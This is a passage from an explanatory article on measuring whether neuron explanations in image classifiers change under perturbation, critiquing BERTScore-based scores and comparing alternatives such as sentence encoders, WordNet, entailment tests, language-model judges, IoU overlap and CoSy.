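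The "more than 80%" figure comes from Network Dissection and does not depend on F1-BERT. At the middle of three perturbation strengths, labels changed for 95.7% and 96.1% of neurons in the two deepest VGG16 layers that Srivastava and colleagues tested. In the last three of ResNet50's four layer groups, the figures were 85.4%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

These percentages seem to come from samples of neurons. The VGG16 figures in this experiment are consistent with samples of about 43 to 51 neurons per layer, far fewer than the 512 in each of the deepest layers. For example, 96.1% matches 49 out of 51. If those 51 neurons were chosen at random, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 80%.

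This is the study's strongest evidence, but it concerns labels from a fixed list, and every change of label counts equally. It doesn't show how often the meaning of a free-text description changes.

### What an average score hides

Srivastava and colleagues publish average F1-BERT scores and standard deviations beside the percentages, so readers can check one against the other. The average alone doesn't show how many descriptions count as changed. One layer averages 0.742, which is above the cutoff, yet 41.8% of its descriptions score at or below the cutoff, so the average must combine descriptions that barely changed with others that changed a lot.

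How low do the flagged descriptions score? Suppose first that all the others are perfectly unchanged and score 1. If m is the average of the flagged ones, then

0.418 · m + 0.582 · 1 = 0.742

m = (0.742 − 0.582) / 0.418 ≈ 0.38

If the other descriptions average 1, the flagged descriptions would average about 0.38, roughly the score of "top of a building" against "red and white colored objects". If the others average less than 1, the flagged average has to be higher to give the same overall average, so 0.38 is a lower limit.

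The standard deviation narrows this down. Two groups of these sizes at 0.38 and 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.30 even with no variation inside either group, but the published value is 0.279. The groups must therefore be a little closer together, which puts the flagged average at 0.41 or more. It can't be just under the cutoff either, because the scores would then be too bunched to reach 0.279. If no score is negative, the flagged average is at most about 0.52. (All this assumes that the percentage and the average come from the same run.)

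That counts in the study's favour, because the 41.8% can't consist only of borderline cases like "containers" and "circular object", and a small shift in the cutoff would probably not eliminate it. But a low score doesn't prove a substantive change. "Vertical lines" and "fencing", for example, score 0.327, which is below the lowest possible flagged average.

A histogram of the scores, or the percentages at a few other cutoffs, would have answered the question directly.

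For designed perturbations on MILAN, the study mostly gives average scores without percentages. In ResNet50's last group of layers, the averages are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.44 as the perturbation gets stronger, so the score rises slightly when it should fall. With Network Dissection, the share of changed labels in the same layers rises from 79.4% to 98.6%. MILAN's descriptions may already have changed as much as they can at the weakest setting, in which case about 0.4 is the score for two unrelated MILAN phrases. The study has no scores for unrelated phrases or for independent descriptions of an undisturbed neuron, although *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports average agreement of only 0.17 to 0.27 between people describing the same neuron.

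## Why related words can outscore synonyms

A language model learns its embeddings by predicting words from the words around them. Words that often appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, even if they mean different things. People paint doors and walls, lean against them and walk into them, so the rest of a sentence often doesn't show which of the two it describes. This is most likely why "doors" and "wall" scored 0.858.

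### Learning words from their neighbours

The process is easiest to follow in word2vec, an older and simpler program than RoBERTa, which Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) describe in *SimLex-999*. Each word w has an embedding r(w), and a separate embedding q(w) for its role as a neighbour of other words. The program estimates the probability of finding the word c near w as

p(c | w) = exp(q(c) · r(w)) / Σᵥ exp(q(v) · r(w))

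where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the embeddings so that word pairs from real text get higher probabilities. Each time "paint" occurs near "doors", r(doors) moves a little towards q(paint), and each time it occurs near "wall", r(wall) moves towards the same point. After millions of sentences, words that share many neighbours lie close together.

RoBERTa learns by filling gaps in sentences, which should have a similar effect. Both "doors" and "wall" fit in "She painted the ___ white". Opposites fit the same gaps even better, since a reviewer could complete "The soup was ___" with either "great" or "terrible".

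### Related, similar and the same

Hill and colleagues separate two relations that such training tends to mix up. "Car" and "bike" are similar because they share wheels and a purpose, while "car" and "petrol" are only related, because they occur together in the world and in text. Raters for an older test set, WordSim-353, mixed the two relations when they scored "coffee" and "cup" above "car" and "train", although coffee is a drink and a cup is a container.

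SimLex-999 is a list of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity alone, with about 50 raters per pair. Most of the pairs came from an experiment in which people wrote the first word that a cue brought to mind, so nearly all are related to some degree. The rating instructions gave "cup" and "mug" as synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" as near-synonyms, and "car" and "tyre" as related words that are not very similar. In the published ratings, "student" and "pupil" got 9.40 out of 10, while "smart" and "dumb" got 0.60 despite being strongly associated.

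Hill and colleagues compared these ratings with the cosines from several embedding models. The correlations ranged from 0.098 to 0.414, while the average correlation between two human raters was 0.67. The neural models did even worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, as we'd expect if association were inflating their cosines. All these models date from 2014 or earlier and give each word one fixed embedding, so the figures don't apply directly to RoBERTa.

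Even a model that reproduced the SimLex-999 ratings perfectly could give a changed neuron explanation a high score. "Car" and "bike" are similar, but replacing one with the other would substantively change a neuron's explanation. Doors and walls are also somewhat similar, as well as related, since both are parts of buildings. A robustness study has to test whether two labels make the same claim, and similar labels can make different ones.

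### A word on its own

A contextual model should do better than word2vec, but only if the word has other words around it. "Fencing" on its own, for example, can mean either fences or the sport.

The people who rated SimLex-999 didn't see the words in sentences either, but Hill and colleagues point out that the other word in a pair can make the meaning clear. Someone who reads "vertical lines" beside "fencing" will think of pickets. In BERTScore, "vertical lines" has no influence on the embedding of "fencing". If that embedding partly reflects the sport, the ambiguity may have contributed to the pair's low score of 0.327. Nobody seems to have tested this guess.

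There is better evidence that BERT embeddings capture similarity less well for short phrases in general. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2022) uses 25,736 phrase pairs that people had rated from 1 to 5 for similarity. It averages the word embeddings in each phrase and correlates the cosine similarity of each pair with its rating. For BERT, the correlation was 0.51 when the phrases averaged four to six words, but only 0.20 when they averaged 2.5 words or fewer. Word2vec reached 0.35 on those shortest phrases, so BERT's low correlation isn't just due to short pairs being hard for every method.

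These figures come from BERT's last layer, which handled short phrases worse than the other layers. BERTScore takes its embeddings from an earlier layer of a different model, and the drop there may be smaller.

### Synonyms that land far apart

Burdick and colleagues also looked at single-word pairs that people had given the top rating, the strongest synonyms in the data. These pairs' cosines averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The table gives some of the highest and lowest.

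| Word | Synonym | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| garbage | trash | 0.96 |
| characterises | characterizes | 0.92 |
| 1.350 | 1.35 | 0.92 |
| approximatly | around | 0.54 |
| 79.0 | seventy-nine | 0.53 |
| fervor | enthusiasm | 0.52 |
| completly | totally | 0.51 |
| laboratoires | laboratories | 0.51 |

These are raw cosines from BERT, so they aren't on the same scale as the 0.858 for "doors" and "wall". "Garbage" and "trash" are about as good a pair of synonyms as "fervor" and "enthusiasm", yet the two pairs' cosines differ by 0.44.

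Burdick and colleagues call the average of 0.76 consistently high, but they also conclude that BERT struggles to identify synonyms. Judging whether 0.76 is high requires a comparison with words that aren't synonyms. Another of their experiments comes close to this by using longer paraphrases to compare word pairs that correspond across the two versions with pairs that don't. Identical words in corresponding places had the highest cosines, but the cosines for different words in corresponding places, which are mostly synonyms, overlapped with the rest, so a synonym was not reliably closer than some other word from the same pair of phrases.

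Several things that have little to do with meaning seem to change the cosine. British and American spellings are close together, while misspellings can be far from a synonym. Numbers match well when both are written in digits and badly when one is written in words. Burdick and colleagues also found that the same word gets less similar embeddings when its position in the phrase differs. The embeddings of "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation" have a cosine of only 0.28, although the phrases mean the same. In neuron explanations, this could lower the score when "objects" moves from fifth place in "the top of round objects" to third in "circular shaped objects".

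Other influences are plausible but haven't been measured this way. A plural label might score lower against a singular one than against another plural. Rare words may score lower than common ones. Hill and colleagues cite "camel" and "dromedary", which are similar in meaning but may not be strongly associated because "dromedary" is so much rarer. Splitting a word into several tokens can also change the score, but Burdick and colleagues averaged each word's tokens into one embedding, so their cosines don't show by how much.

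### A crowded space

If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two random ones would be nearly at right angles, with a cosine near 0. BERTScore's default model scores pairs of random sentences at about 0.83, the cosine of a 34-degree angle. The matching and the shared common words explain part of this, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the "learned geometry" of the embeddings may also contribute. A common picture of that geometry is a narrow cone, in which all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have high cosines.

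A toy model shows what a cone can and can't explain. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a component common to all words and a component of its own, at right angles to the common one. Let s be the common component's share of the squared length, and let r be the cosine between two words' own components. If both words have the same s, then

cos = s + (1 − s) · r

With s = 0.8, two words whose own components have nothing in common still have a cosine of 0.80. Unless r is negative, all cosines fall between 0.80 and 1, but their order doesn't change. So a simple cone like this makes scores hard to interpret, though it doesn't make related words score higher than synonyms.

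The order can change if s varies. Take two synonyms with r = 0.5 and s = 0.8, and two merely related words with r = 0.2 and s = 0.9:

synonyms: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

related words: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The related words now score higher than the synonyms, even though their own components are less similar. We don't know whether s varies this much among the words in neuron explanations.

### Opposites and errors in longer texts

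Most tests of whether BERTScore detects a wrong word use whole sentences. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, edited 100 English restaurant reviews by hand. For example, they made two versions of "But the staff was so horrible to us", one that replaced "horrible" with "nice", which reversed the sentiment, and one that replaced "us" with "him", which didn't. The versions with reversed sentiment averaged a BERTScore of 0.85, within three points of the versions that kept the sentiment.

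The score of 0.85 is weaker evidence against BERTScore than it seems, because most of it came from the unchanged words. The small gap between the two kinds of edit is better evidence. It suggests that replacing a word with its opposite lowers the score little more than replacing one pronoun with another. Saadany and Orăsan attribute this to opposites occurring in similar contexts.

BERTScore did better on real translations. Saadany and Orăsan had 1,400 English tweets machine-translated into four languages and back into English, and the average score fell steadily as sentiment errors increased. But for tweets translated from Arabic and Spanish, translations with correct and incorrect sentiment scored only 8 points apart on average. Individual scores could be badly wrong. A translation that turned an "amount of happiness" into an "amount of anger" got 0.89, while one that kept the sentiment,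 rendering "Sweetie like clouds" as "My love is like clouds", got 0.52.

In *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) used a harder test of 400 tweets, 300 of which had errors only in the words that carry sentiment. They asked for reference translations that kept as much of the machine translation's wording as possible. None of the three measures they tried, including BERTScore, correlated above 0.39 with human ratings of how well the translations preserved sentiment.

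Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, came close to isolating the effect of shared wording on the score. They took German sentences that each had a faulty machine translation and two correct English translations. A translator had written one correct version from the German alone, and an editor had produced the other by correcting the machine's output. Hanna and Bojar used one correct version as the reference and checked whether BERTScore rated the other correct version above the faulty one.

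BERTScore was right 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of error, when the translator's version was the reference. When the editor's version was the reference, it was right at most 50% of the time for every type except untranslated words (72.7%). For wrongly chosen words, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 46.2%, slightly below chance. The faulty translations were the same in both tests, but the edited reference shared most of its wording with the faulty translation, and this overlap outweighed the errors.

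MILAN's descriptions carry a similar risk. The same model generates the old and new descriptions, and it tends to repeat certain phrases, such as "colored objects", which can appear in both regardless of what the neuron responds to.

Hanna and Bojar also found that BERTScore works well in some conditions. On a set of German sentences that each test a particular difficulty, it scored the correct translation higher 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU, and it made no mistakes on ambiguous words. On essays by learners of English, average scores fell as more errors remained in the text. But sentences with five errors still averaged 0.812, while the pairs of correct translations in the experiment with edited references averaged 0.587. These scores use the default rescaling. If the 0.642 cutoff does too, the average pair of correct translations would fall below it and count as changed.

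*MedMeta*, by Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), has an example with longer texts. Seven language models wrote conclusions for 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In one condition the models received the real abstracts of those studies, and in another, abstracts with the factual claims reversed. A panel of other language models graded the conclusions from 0 to 5, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of people with medical or biological training. The average grades fell from 2.55–3.16 with the real abstracts to about 1 with the reversed ones. BERTScore, which compared each conclusion with the published one, went from 0.835–0.855 to 0.840–0.845, rising slightly for five of the seven models.

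Ha and colleagues got nearly the same BERTScores when the models saw no abstracts at all, so the result doesn't show that negation in particular is the problem. The score seems to depend mainly on the medical vocabulary and style that all the conclusions share. Two-word labels share much less vocabulary, so MedMeta is a weaker guide to neuron explanations than the studies of single words are.

### Doors, walls and buildings

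"Doors" scored 0.858 against "wall" and 0.604 against "buildings". Both words are related to doors, so the difference may come from the kind of relation. Doors and walls are both parts of a building, and one word can replace the other in many sentences about painting, repairing or leaning. A building contains doors, and the two words often occur together, but they're less interchangeable because sentences about demolishing a building or working in one rarely fit a door. If RoBERTa's training rewards interchangeability, "wall" should be closer to "doors" than "buildings" is.

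That is a hypothesis about two pairs, formed after the scores were known. Grammatical number would predict the opposite result, because "doors" and "buildings" are both plural and "wall" is singular. If number affects these scores, some other effect outweighs it. Either score could also have changed if a token's best match was one of the markers at the ends of a text.

The difference to explain may be small, because with the default model the rescaled gap of 0.254 corresponds to a raw gap of about 0.04.

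A researcher could easily test these ideas by scoring "doors" against "walls" and "building" to isolate the effect of grammatical number, then against "windows" and "floors", which are also parts of a building, and against near-synonyms such as "doorways" and "entrances". The interchangeability explanation would gain support if other parts of a building regularly outscored the word for the whole. If "wall" outscored "entrances", that would be a concrete case of a related word outscoring a near-synonym. Putting each label into the same short sentence, such as "This is a picture of doors", would show how much the scores depend on the missing context, although the repeated words would raise every score.

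### Good rankings and single verdicts

There is good evidence that BERTScore ranks translation systems much as people do, but that evidence concerns averages. Zhang and colleagues also recommend it for analysing specific examples, where they found it more reliable than BLEU. That finding is well supported too, but it only compares BERTScore with a weaker measure.

Suppose each score equals the true similarity plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over a test set of 3,000 sentences reduces that standard deviation to 0.1/√3000, or about 0.002, so a true difference of 0.01 between two systems is easy to see. For a single pair of descriptions, it stays at 0.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, a pair whose true similarity is 0.05 from the cutoff scores on the wrong side of it 31% of the time.

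Ranking can also cancel errors that aren't random. If BERTScore overrates related words by the same amount for two translation systems, the excess cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The excess remains when we compare a score with a fixed cutoff, and repeating the measurement won't remove it, because the same model with the same settings will give "doors" and "wall" 0.858 every time.

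Even the rankings become less reliable when the systems are close. Zhang and colleagues built artificial systems by mixing the outputs of real ones, drew 100 at a time, and checked how often the system with the highest F1 was also the one people rated best. This happened 82.4% of the time for German-to-English translation, but only 17.5% of the time for Czech-to-English.

A robustness study applies the cutoff to each neuron before averaging the results into a percentage, so some of the results it averages may be wrong. If disturbances tend to push explanations towards related concepts, as from "doors" to "wall", a larger sample makes the percentage more precise but doesn't correct the error.

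## Other ways to compare two explanations

A researcher who doesn't trust the BERTScore result for "doors" and "wall" can compare the labels in other ways, such as using another embedding model or going back to the images. These methods don't all measure the same kind of similarity, and some have little evidence behind them so far.

### One embedding for the whole phrase

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a single embedding, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine between their embeddings. Unlike BERTScore, this method doesn't match tokens, so it compares "vertical lines" with "fencing" using one vector for each phrase.

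Two encoders are common in research on neuron explanations. One is all-mpnet-base-v2, or mpnet for short, which was trained on pairs of sentences. The other is CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained together with an image encoder on images and their captions. This training raises the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowers the cosines between mismatched images and captions.

mpnet's cosine is therefore closest to a measure of meaning, while CLIP's should also reflect whether two texts could caption the same pictures. That might bring "vertical lines" and "fencing" closer together, which is right if the question is whether they pick out the same images. But it might also bring "doors" and "wall" together, because a photograph of a door usually has a wall in it. Nobody seems to have published either encoder's scores for these pairs.

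Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used cosine similarity from both CLIP and mpnet to grade labels for neurons in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. Network Dissection's labels averaged 0.693 with CLIP and 0.295 with mpnet. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.990 and 0.975 when it could choose from the class names themselves. The gap between poor labels and nearly perfect ones thus takes up only about 0.3 of CLIP's scale, and CLIP's scores have a high floor, much like raw BERTScores. The encoders also rank the two older methods differently, with MILAN slightly above Network Dissection under CLIP and slightly below it under mpnet.

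Bai and colleagues compared MILAN with Describe-and-Dissect on the same kind of task, using BERTScore and both cosines. MILAN's scores fall short of a perfect 1, and the last column below gives the share of that shortfall that Describe-and-Dissect removes. This share makes the three scores comparable, and rescaling BERTScore wouldn't change it.

| Text score | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect | Share of the distance closed |
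|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 0.708 | 0.760 | 18% |
| mpnet cosine | 0.279 | 0.459 | 25% |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.829 | 4% |

People rated Describe-and-Dissect much higher than MILAN, with averages of 4.15 and 3.21 out of 5. The three scores are also higher for Describe-and-Dissect. This doesn't establish that mpnet matches human judgment better than BERTScore does, because the ratings are for neurons in hidden layers, and the raters compared each description with ten pictures instead of a class name.

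How well a metric judges single pairs depends on how much its scores vary from neuron to neuron, as well as on the gap between averages. If BERTScores varied by only 0.005, a gap of 0.008 would separate the methods more cleanly than mpnet's gap of 0.18 would if its scores varied by 0.2. Bai and colleagues report only the averages, so mpnet's bigger gap doesn't show that it judges single pairs better.

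Tests on word lists get closer to the problem of "doors" and "wall". Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tried seven embedding models on SimLex-999, which has ratings for similarity, and on MEN-3000, which has ratings for relatedness. With single words as input, mpnet's cosines had a correlation of 0.536 with the similarity ratings and 0.774 with the relatedness ratings. The best similarity result for any model was 0.692, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for older embeddings of the word2vec kind. So the newer models are better at this, but all seven still did better on relatedness, even with the most favourable input format for each. (The two lists contain different pairs, so MEN-3000 may simply be easier.)

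The input format greatly affected how well some models' scores correlated with the similarity ratings. The correlation for voyage-3, a commercial encoder, was −0.071 with bare words and 0.587 when each word followed the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:". For mpnet, that phrase lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.510. Ranjan chose the best format using the same pairs used to evaluate it, which inflates the higher figures a little. Still, researchers who feed bare one-word labels to an untested encoder in a robustness study could get almost meaningless scores without noticing.

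Adding context may not help BERTScore in the same way. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Garcia put different words into the same sentence about going to the airport. The embedding of "coach" should be closer to that of "bus" than "bicycle", but BERT placed the synonym closer in fewer than half of such cases.

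*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports a related failure with opposites. In Pythia, a family of language models, cosine similarity separated synonyms from antonyms modestly at the first layer and not at all in later layers. A classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell them apart, so the activations contained information that cosine similarity didn't reflect. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which builds a large graph of Turkish synonyms, cites earlier findings that words for members of the same category, like "cat" and "dog", can also score as high as synonyms. It calls a simple similarity cutoff unreliable for finding synonyms. This evidence gives no reason to count on an encoder to handle "doors" and "wall" better than BERTScore does, though it might well do so.

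### Looking the words up

A lexical database can record how two words are related, whereas cosine similarity only measures how close they are. WordNet, the best-known one for English, groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones. It also links parts to wholes.

A researcher can use WordNet to sort changed labels by how the old and new words are related. A car is a kind of vehicle, so a change from "vehicle" to "car" narrows the label. Neither doors nor walls are a kind of the other, so a change from "doors" to "wall" would count as substantive. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish narrowing from broadening, because it gives a change from "animals" to "dogs" the same score as a change from "dogs" to "animals".

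A comparison should keep the relation between two terms and not reduce it to a distance. If "cat" and "dog" share a broader term one link above both, they are two links apart, and so are "dog" and the term two links above it. Changing "dog" to "cat" replaces the claim about the neuron, while changing it to the term two links above only makes the claim vaguer.

WordNet would cover few of the fifteen pairs published in the 2023 study, since only two ("doors" and "wall", "doors" and "buildings") have a single word on each side. It has no entry for "the top of round objects", and looking up just the main noun would reduce "red colored object with text" to "object". Someone would have to choose whether "fencing" means the barrier or the sport, and even then its relation to "lines" wouldn't show that both labels fit a picket fence. WordNet suits Network Dissection better because the labels there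 are mostly single words. It could distinguish changes to a broader or narrower term from changes to a different object.

A language model's embeddings might fill the gaps in the database. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise six relations from pairs of embeddings. The embeddings captured one-way relations like broader and narrower only moderately well, and synonymy less well. They also describe an earlier test of broader and narrower terms, in which accuracy was above 90% when the classifier had seen one word of the pair in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. A classifier like that may have learned which words tend to be broad rather than how two particular words are related.

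### Does each label follow from the other?

Testing for entailment shows the direction of a change and also works on phrases. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Language researchers have trained models to detect entailment, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled. To compare two neuron explanations, a researcher could put each into a sentence, such as "This region shows car windows", and use one of these models to test whether the old explanation's sentence entails the new one's, and vice versa.

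If each label implies the other, they mean the same thing. If only one implies the other, the new label is narrower or broader than the old one. If neither implies the other, the labels make different claims, though both could still be true of one region.

The advantage of testing entailment in both directions is that the three published narrowings, which F1-BERT scored very differently, would all get the same verdict. "Car windows", "blue skies" and "green grass" each entail the older label, but the older label doesn't entail them. "Doors" and "wall" should fail in both directions. So should "vertical lines" and "fencing", since some fences have only horizontal rails and many vertical lines belong to shirts or blinds. The test compares the labels' strict dictionary meanings, so its result doesn't change when a neuron's top images all happen to show picket fences.

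The sentence around the label affects how strongly one label supports another. "This picture contains a door" makes "This picture contains a wall" very likely, so a model that accepts likely inferences might accept this one. "This region shows a door" gives much less support to "This region shows a wall".

Requiring entailment in both directions also makes false alarms more likely than missed changes. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time in each direction, with independent errors. It would then accept a real paraphrase only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, a false alarm rate of 19%, but it would accept a pair like "doors" and "wall" only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Such errors would tend to make an explanation method look more fragile than it is. These rates are invented, though, and there seems to be no published test of two-way entailment on neuron explanations.

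### Asking a language model

A more flexible option is to show both labels to a large language model and ask whether they name the same concept. The prompt can specify what the researcher means by "same" and allow the answer "it depends on the images", which is probably the best answer for "vertical lines" and "fencing". A capable current model would very likely classify "doors" and "wall" as different. Pairs are harder to judge when the researcher has to decide how much difference the prompt should allow.

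In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rates how well a predicted description matches an expected one, from 1 to 5. In the prompt's worked examples, "dogs and cats" gets a 2 against "farm animals", and "jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 against "music". By that standard, "wall" would probably get a 2 or 3 against "doors", and "car windows" a 4 against "vehicle windows". The prompt also tells the model to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5. That may be reasonable for grading predictions, but in a robustness study it would give some narrowed explanations a perfect score, making missed changes more likely.

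*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) has a language model score each word pair for similarity and for relatedness. Its prompt assigns synonyms high similarity and low relatedness, and pairs with complementary roles the reverse. A single cosine blurs this distinction for "doors" and "wall". The prompt also tells the model not to invent a story to connect unrelated words, presumably because language models are good at inventing one. This instruction could cause errors with neuron explanations, because a story such as "the lines are the pickets of a fence" is true for some neurons.

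A third kind of prompt includes the neuron's inputs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has the judge read a text that activates a language model's neuron, with the activations marked, and choose the more accurate of two descriptions. The judge can declare a tie and is instructed not to prefer a description for being longer or more detailed. A tie can mean that the descriptions are equally accurate or equally inaccurate, so a researcher who counted ties as "same explanation" would include pairs in which both descriptions are wrong.

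The evidence on how accurate such judges are on short labels is indirect. The panel of language models in MedMeta agreed fairly well with trained people, but on far longer texts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used GPT-3.5 to write and sort example sentences for explanations like "years between 2000 and 2003". They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid, with most mistakes on explanations about spelling. Deciding whether "2001" is in that range is easier than deciding whether "plants" and "green grass" are the same concept.

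The warnings in these prompts point to biases that their designers expected, but they don't show how large those biases are or whether the warnings remove them. A researcher can easily swap the order of the labels or reword the question and count how many verdicts change. A judge can give consistent answers that are wrong, so the researcher also needs a sample of pairs that people have judged to estimate the judge's error rate and correct the final count for it.

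### Comparing what the labels pick out

All the methods so far use only the wording of the labels, except the judge given activating text. A researcher can test whether two labels pick out the same things by applying both to one set of images and measuring the overlap.

Take ten images. Four show picket fences, two show fences with only horizontal rails, one shows a striped shirt, one shows a vertical blind, and two show none of these. "Vertical lines" applies to the picket fences, the shirt and the blind, six images in all. "Fencing" applies to the six fences. The labels share four images out of the eight that at least one of them covers, so

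IoU = 4 / 8 = 0.50

If the set had contained only the picket fences and the two unrelated images, the same labels would have had an IoU of 4/4 = 1, because the images on which they disagree would have been missing. MILAN's top 15 images could easily lack such images too, so the overlap has to be measured on a broader set.

The IoU of "doors" and "wall" depends on whether we count images or pixels. Suppose six images show a door in a wall and two show a wall without a door. The IoU is 6/8 = 0.75 over whole images, which looks like a near-match, but about 0 over pixels. Comparing pixels is fairer for MILAN because it describes image regions.

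The next step is to compare each label with the neuron. The three imaginary neurons below respond to different groups among the ten images with the fences.

| The neuron responds to | IoU with "vertical lines" | IoU with "fencing" |
|---|---|---|
| Picket fences only | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Everything with vertical lines | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| All fences | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

For the first neuron, replacing one label with the other does not reduce accuracy. For the second, changing "vertical lines" to "fencing" replaces a perfect description with a mediocre one, entirely because of the four images that only one of the labels covers.

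Huang and colleagues make a similar point about language-model neurons. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the explanation "years 2000 and 2001" could still score perfectly on a random sample of text, because "2001" might never come up. They therefore treated each explanation as the set of phrases it covers and tested sentences containing those phrases, along with text that activated the neuron. They sampled 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier test. On average, only 64% of the inputs that an explanation covered activated its neuron, and the explanation covered only half of the inputs that activated the neuron.

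A person or a model still has to decide which images a label applies to. Network Dissection's image collection is already labeled with the words it uses, but phrases like "rounded edges in pictures" need human raters or a model such as CLIP, and their mistakes affect the measured overlap. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend testing explanations on different images from those used to produce them. In a robustness study, that would mean testing both the old and the new label on fresh, undisturbed images.

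### Which activation metrics pass the sanity checks

IoU is one of many ways to compare a label with a neuron's activations. In their 2025 paper on sanity checks, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such metrics. Their first example uses a neuron that responds only to pets, and a set of six images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They define recall as the share of activating images that the label covers, and precision as the share of covered images that activate the neuron.

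| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from the vaguer "animal", and precision can't tell it from the narrower "dog". Only IoU singles out the right label.

The two checks generalise this. One randomly removes half of the images that a correct label covers, which makes the label too narrow. The other adds random images until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to drop for more than 90% of neurons, both in real networks and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

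Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), IoU and F1. The cosine here is between the neuron's activations on many images and a list of which images contain the concept, not between two text embeddings. F1 combines the precision and recall in the table above, not the token matches in F1-BERT. The result therefore doesn't validate BERTScore or any other text score.

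Passing the checks is also only a minimum requirement. A second experiment used neurons whose correct labels were known and tested whether the metrics scored those labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.877 out of 1. F1 and IoU scored 0.814, only slightly above precision, which scored 0.804 despite having failed one of the checks.

### Drawing pictures from the labels

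CoSy generates its own images, so nobody has to label existing ones. Kopf and colleagues tested it on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and randomly chosen class names scored 0.44 to 0.49, about chance. So CoSy clearly separates right labels from wrong ones for concrete objects that an image generator can draw.

MILAN's descriptions of neurons in the second-to-last layers of six networks had low average CoSy scores, between 0.44 and 0.65. Kopf and colleagues suggest that this is partly because abstract descriptions like "white areas" and "similar patterns" are hard to illustrate. A low CoSy score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator couldn't illustrate it. If many of the descriptions are wrong, a new one that differs from the original may be no less accurate. *Interpreting Language Models Through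 Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists text similarity as a way to evaluate descriptions when the right answer is known, but a MILAN description of a hidden neuron is not a known right answer, whether it came before or after the disturbance.

CoSy is also weak at detecting labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues equate its two scores with metrics that failed a check in which half the images covered by a label are removed. In real networks, the scores fell for only 53% and 60% of neurons. To see why, suppose a neuron responds to all vertical lines. An image generator given the prompt "fencing" will probably draw mostly picket fences, and the neuron will respond to nearly all of them. "Fencing" can then score about as high as "vertical lines", although it leaves out the vertical lines on shirts and blinds.

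A researcher could reduce this problem by generating pictures that fit only one of the labels, such as vertical lines with no fence and a fence with no vertical lines. For "doors" and "wall", a blank wall or a door leaning against a tree would be more informative than a typical generated door, which will usually have some wall around it.

### Which question each method can answer

| Method | Question | What it needs besides the two labels |
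|---|---|---|
| mpnet cosine | Are the labels close in meaning or topic? | Nothing |
| CLIP text cosine | Could they caption similar pictures? | Nothing |
| WordNet | Is one word a synonym, a broader or narrower term, or a sibling of the other? | A choice of word senses |
| Two-way entailment | Does each label follow from the other? | A sentence to put them in |
| Language-model judge | Do they name the same concept, in the sense that the prompt defines? | A prompt and hand-judged pairs |
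| Overlap on shared images | Do they pick out the same images or regions? | Images, and a decision about where each label applies |
| Activation metrics, CoSy | How well does each label fit the neuron? | The network, and labelled or generated images |

The first five can help find pairs that deserve a closer look, but none of them can test fit, even with a better text model. A text-only score depends only on the two labels, so "vertical lines" and "fencing" get the same score whichever neuron they describe. The two labels fit the neuron for picket fences equally well, but one fits twice as well as the other for the neuron that responds to everything with vertical lines. No single score can be right about both neurons, so showing that two differently worded labels fit equally well requires the neuron's activations.

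## Reference scores for unchanged and unrelated explanations

An F1-BERT score for a neuron's old and new descriptions means little until we know what other pairs score. Srivastava and colleagues would count a neuron that scores 0.6 as changed. But if two descriptions of an undisturbed neuron usually score about 0.6, that score is no sign of a change, and if descriptions of two unrelated neurons usually score about 0.6, the old explanation may be gone entirely.

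A reference score is the score for pairs of explanations already known to be unchanged or unrelated. The 2023 study has none for undisturbed or unrelated neurons, but other work on neuron explanations includes a few and suggests ways to get the rest.

### Two people describing one neuron

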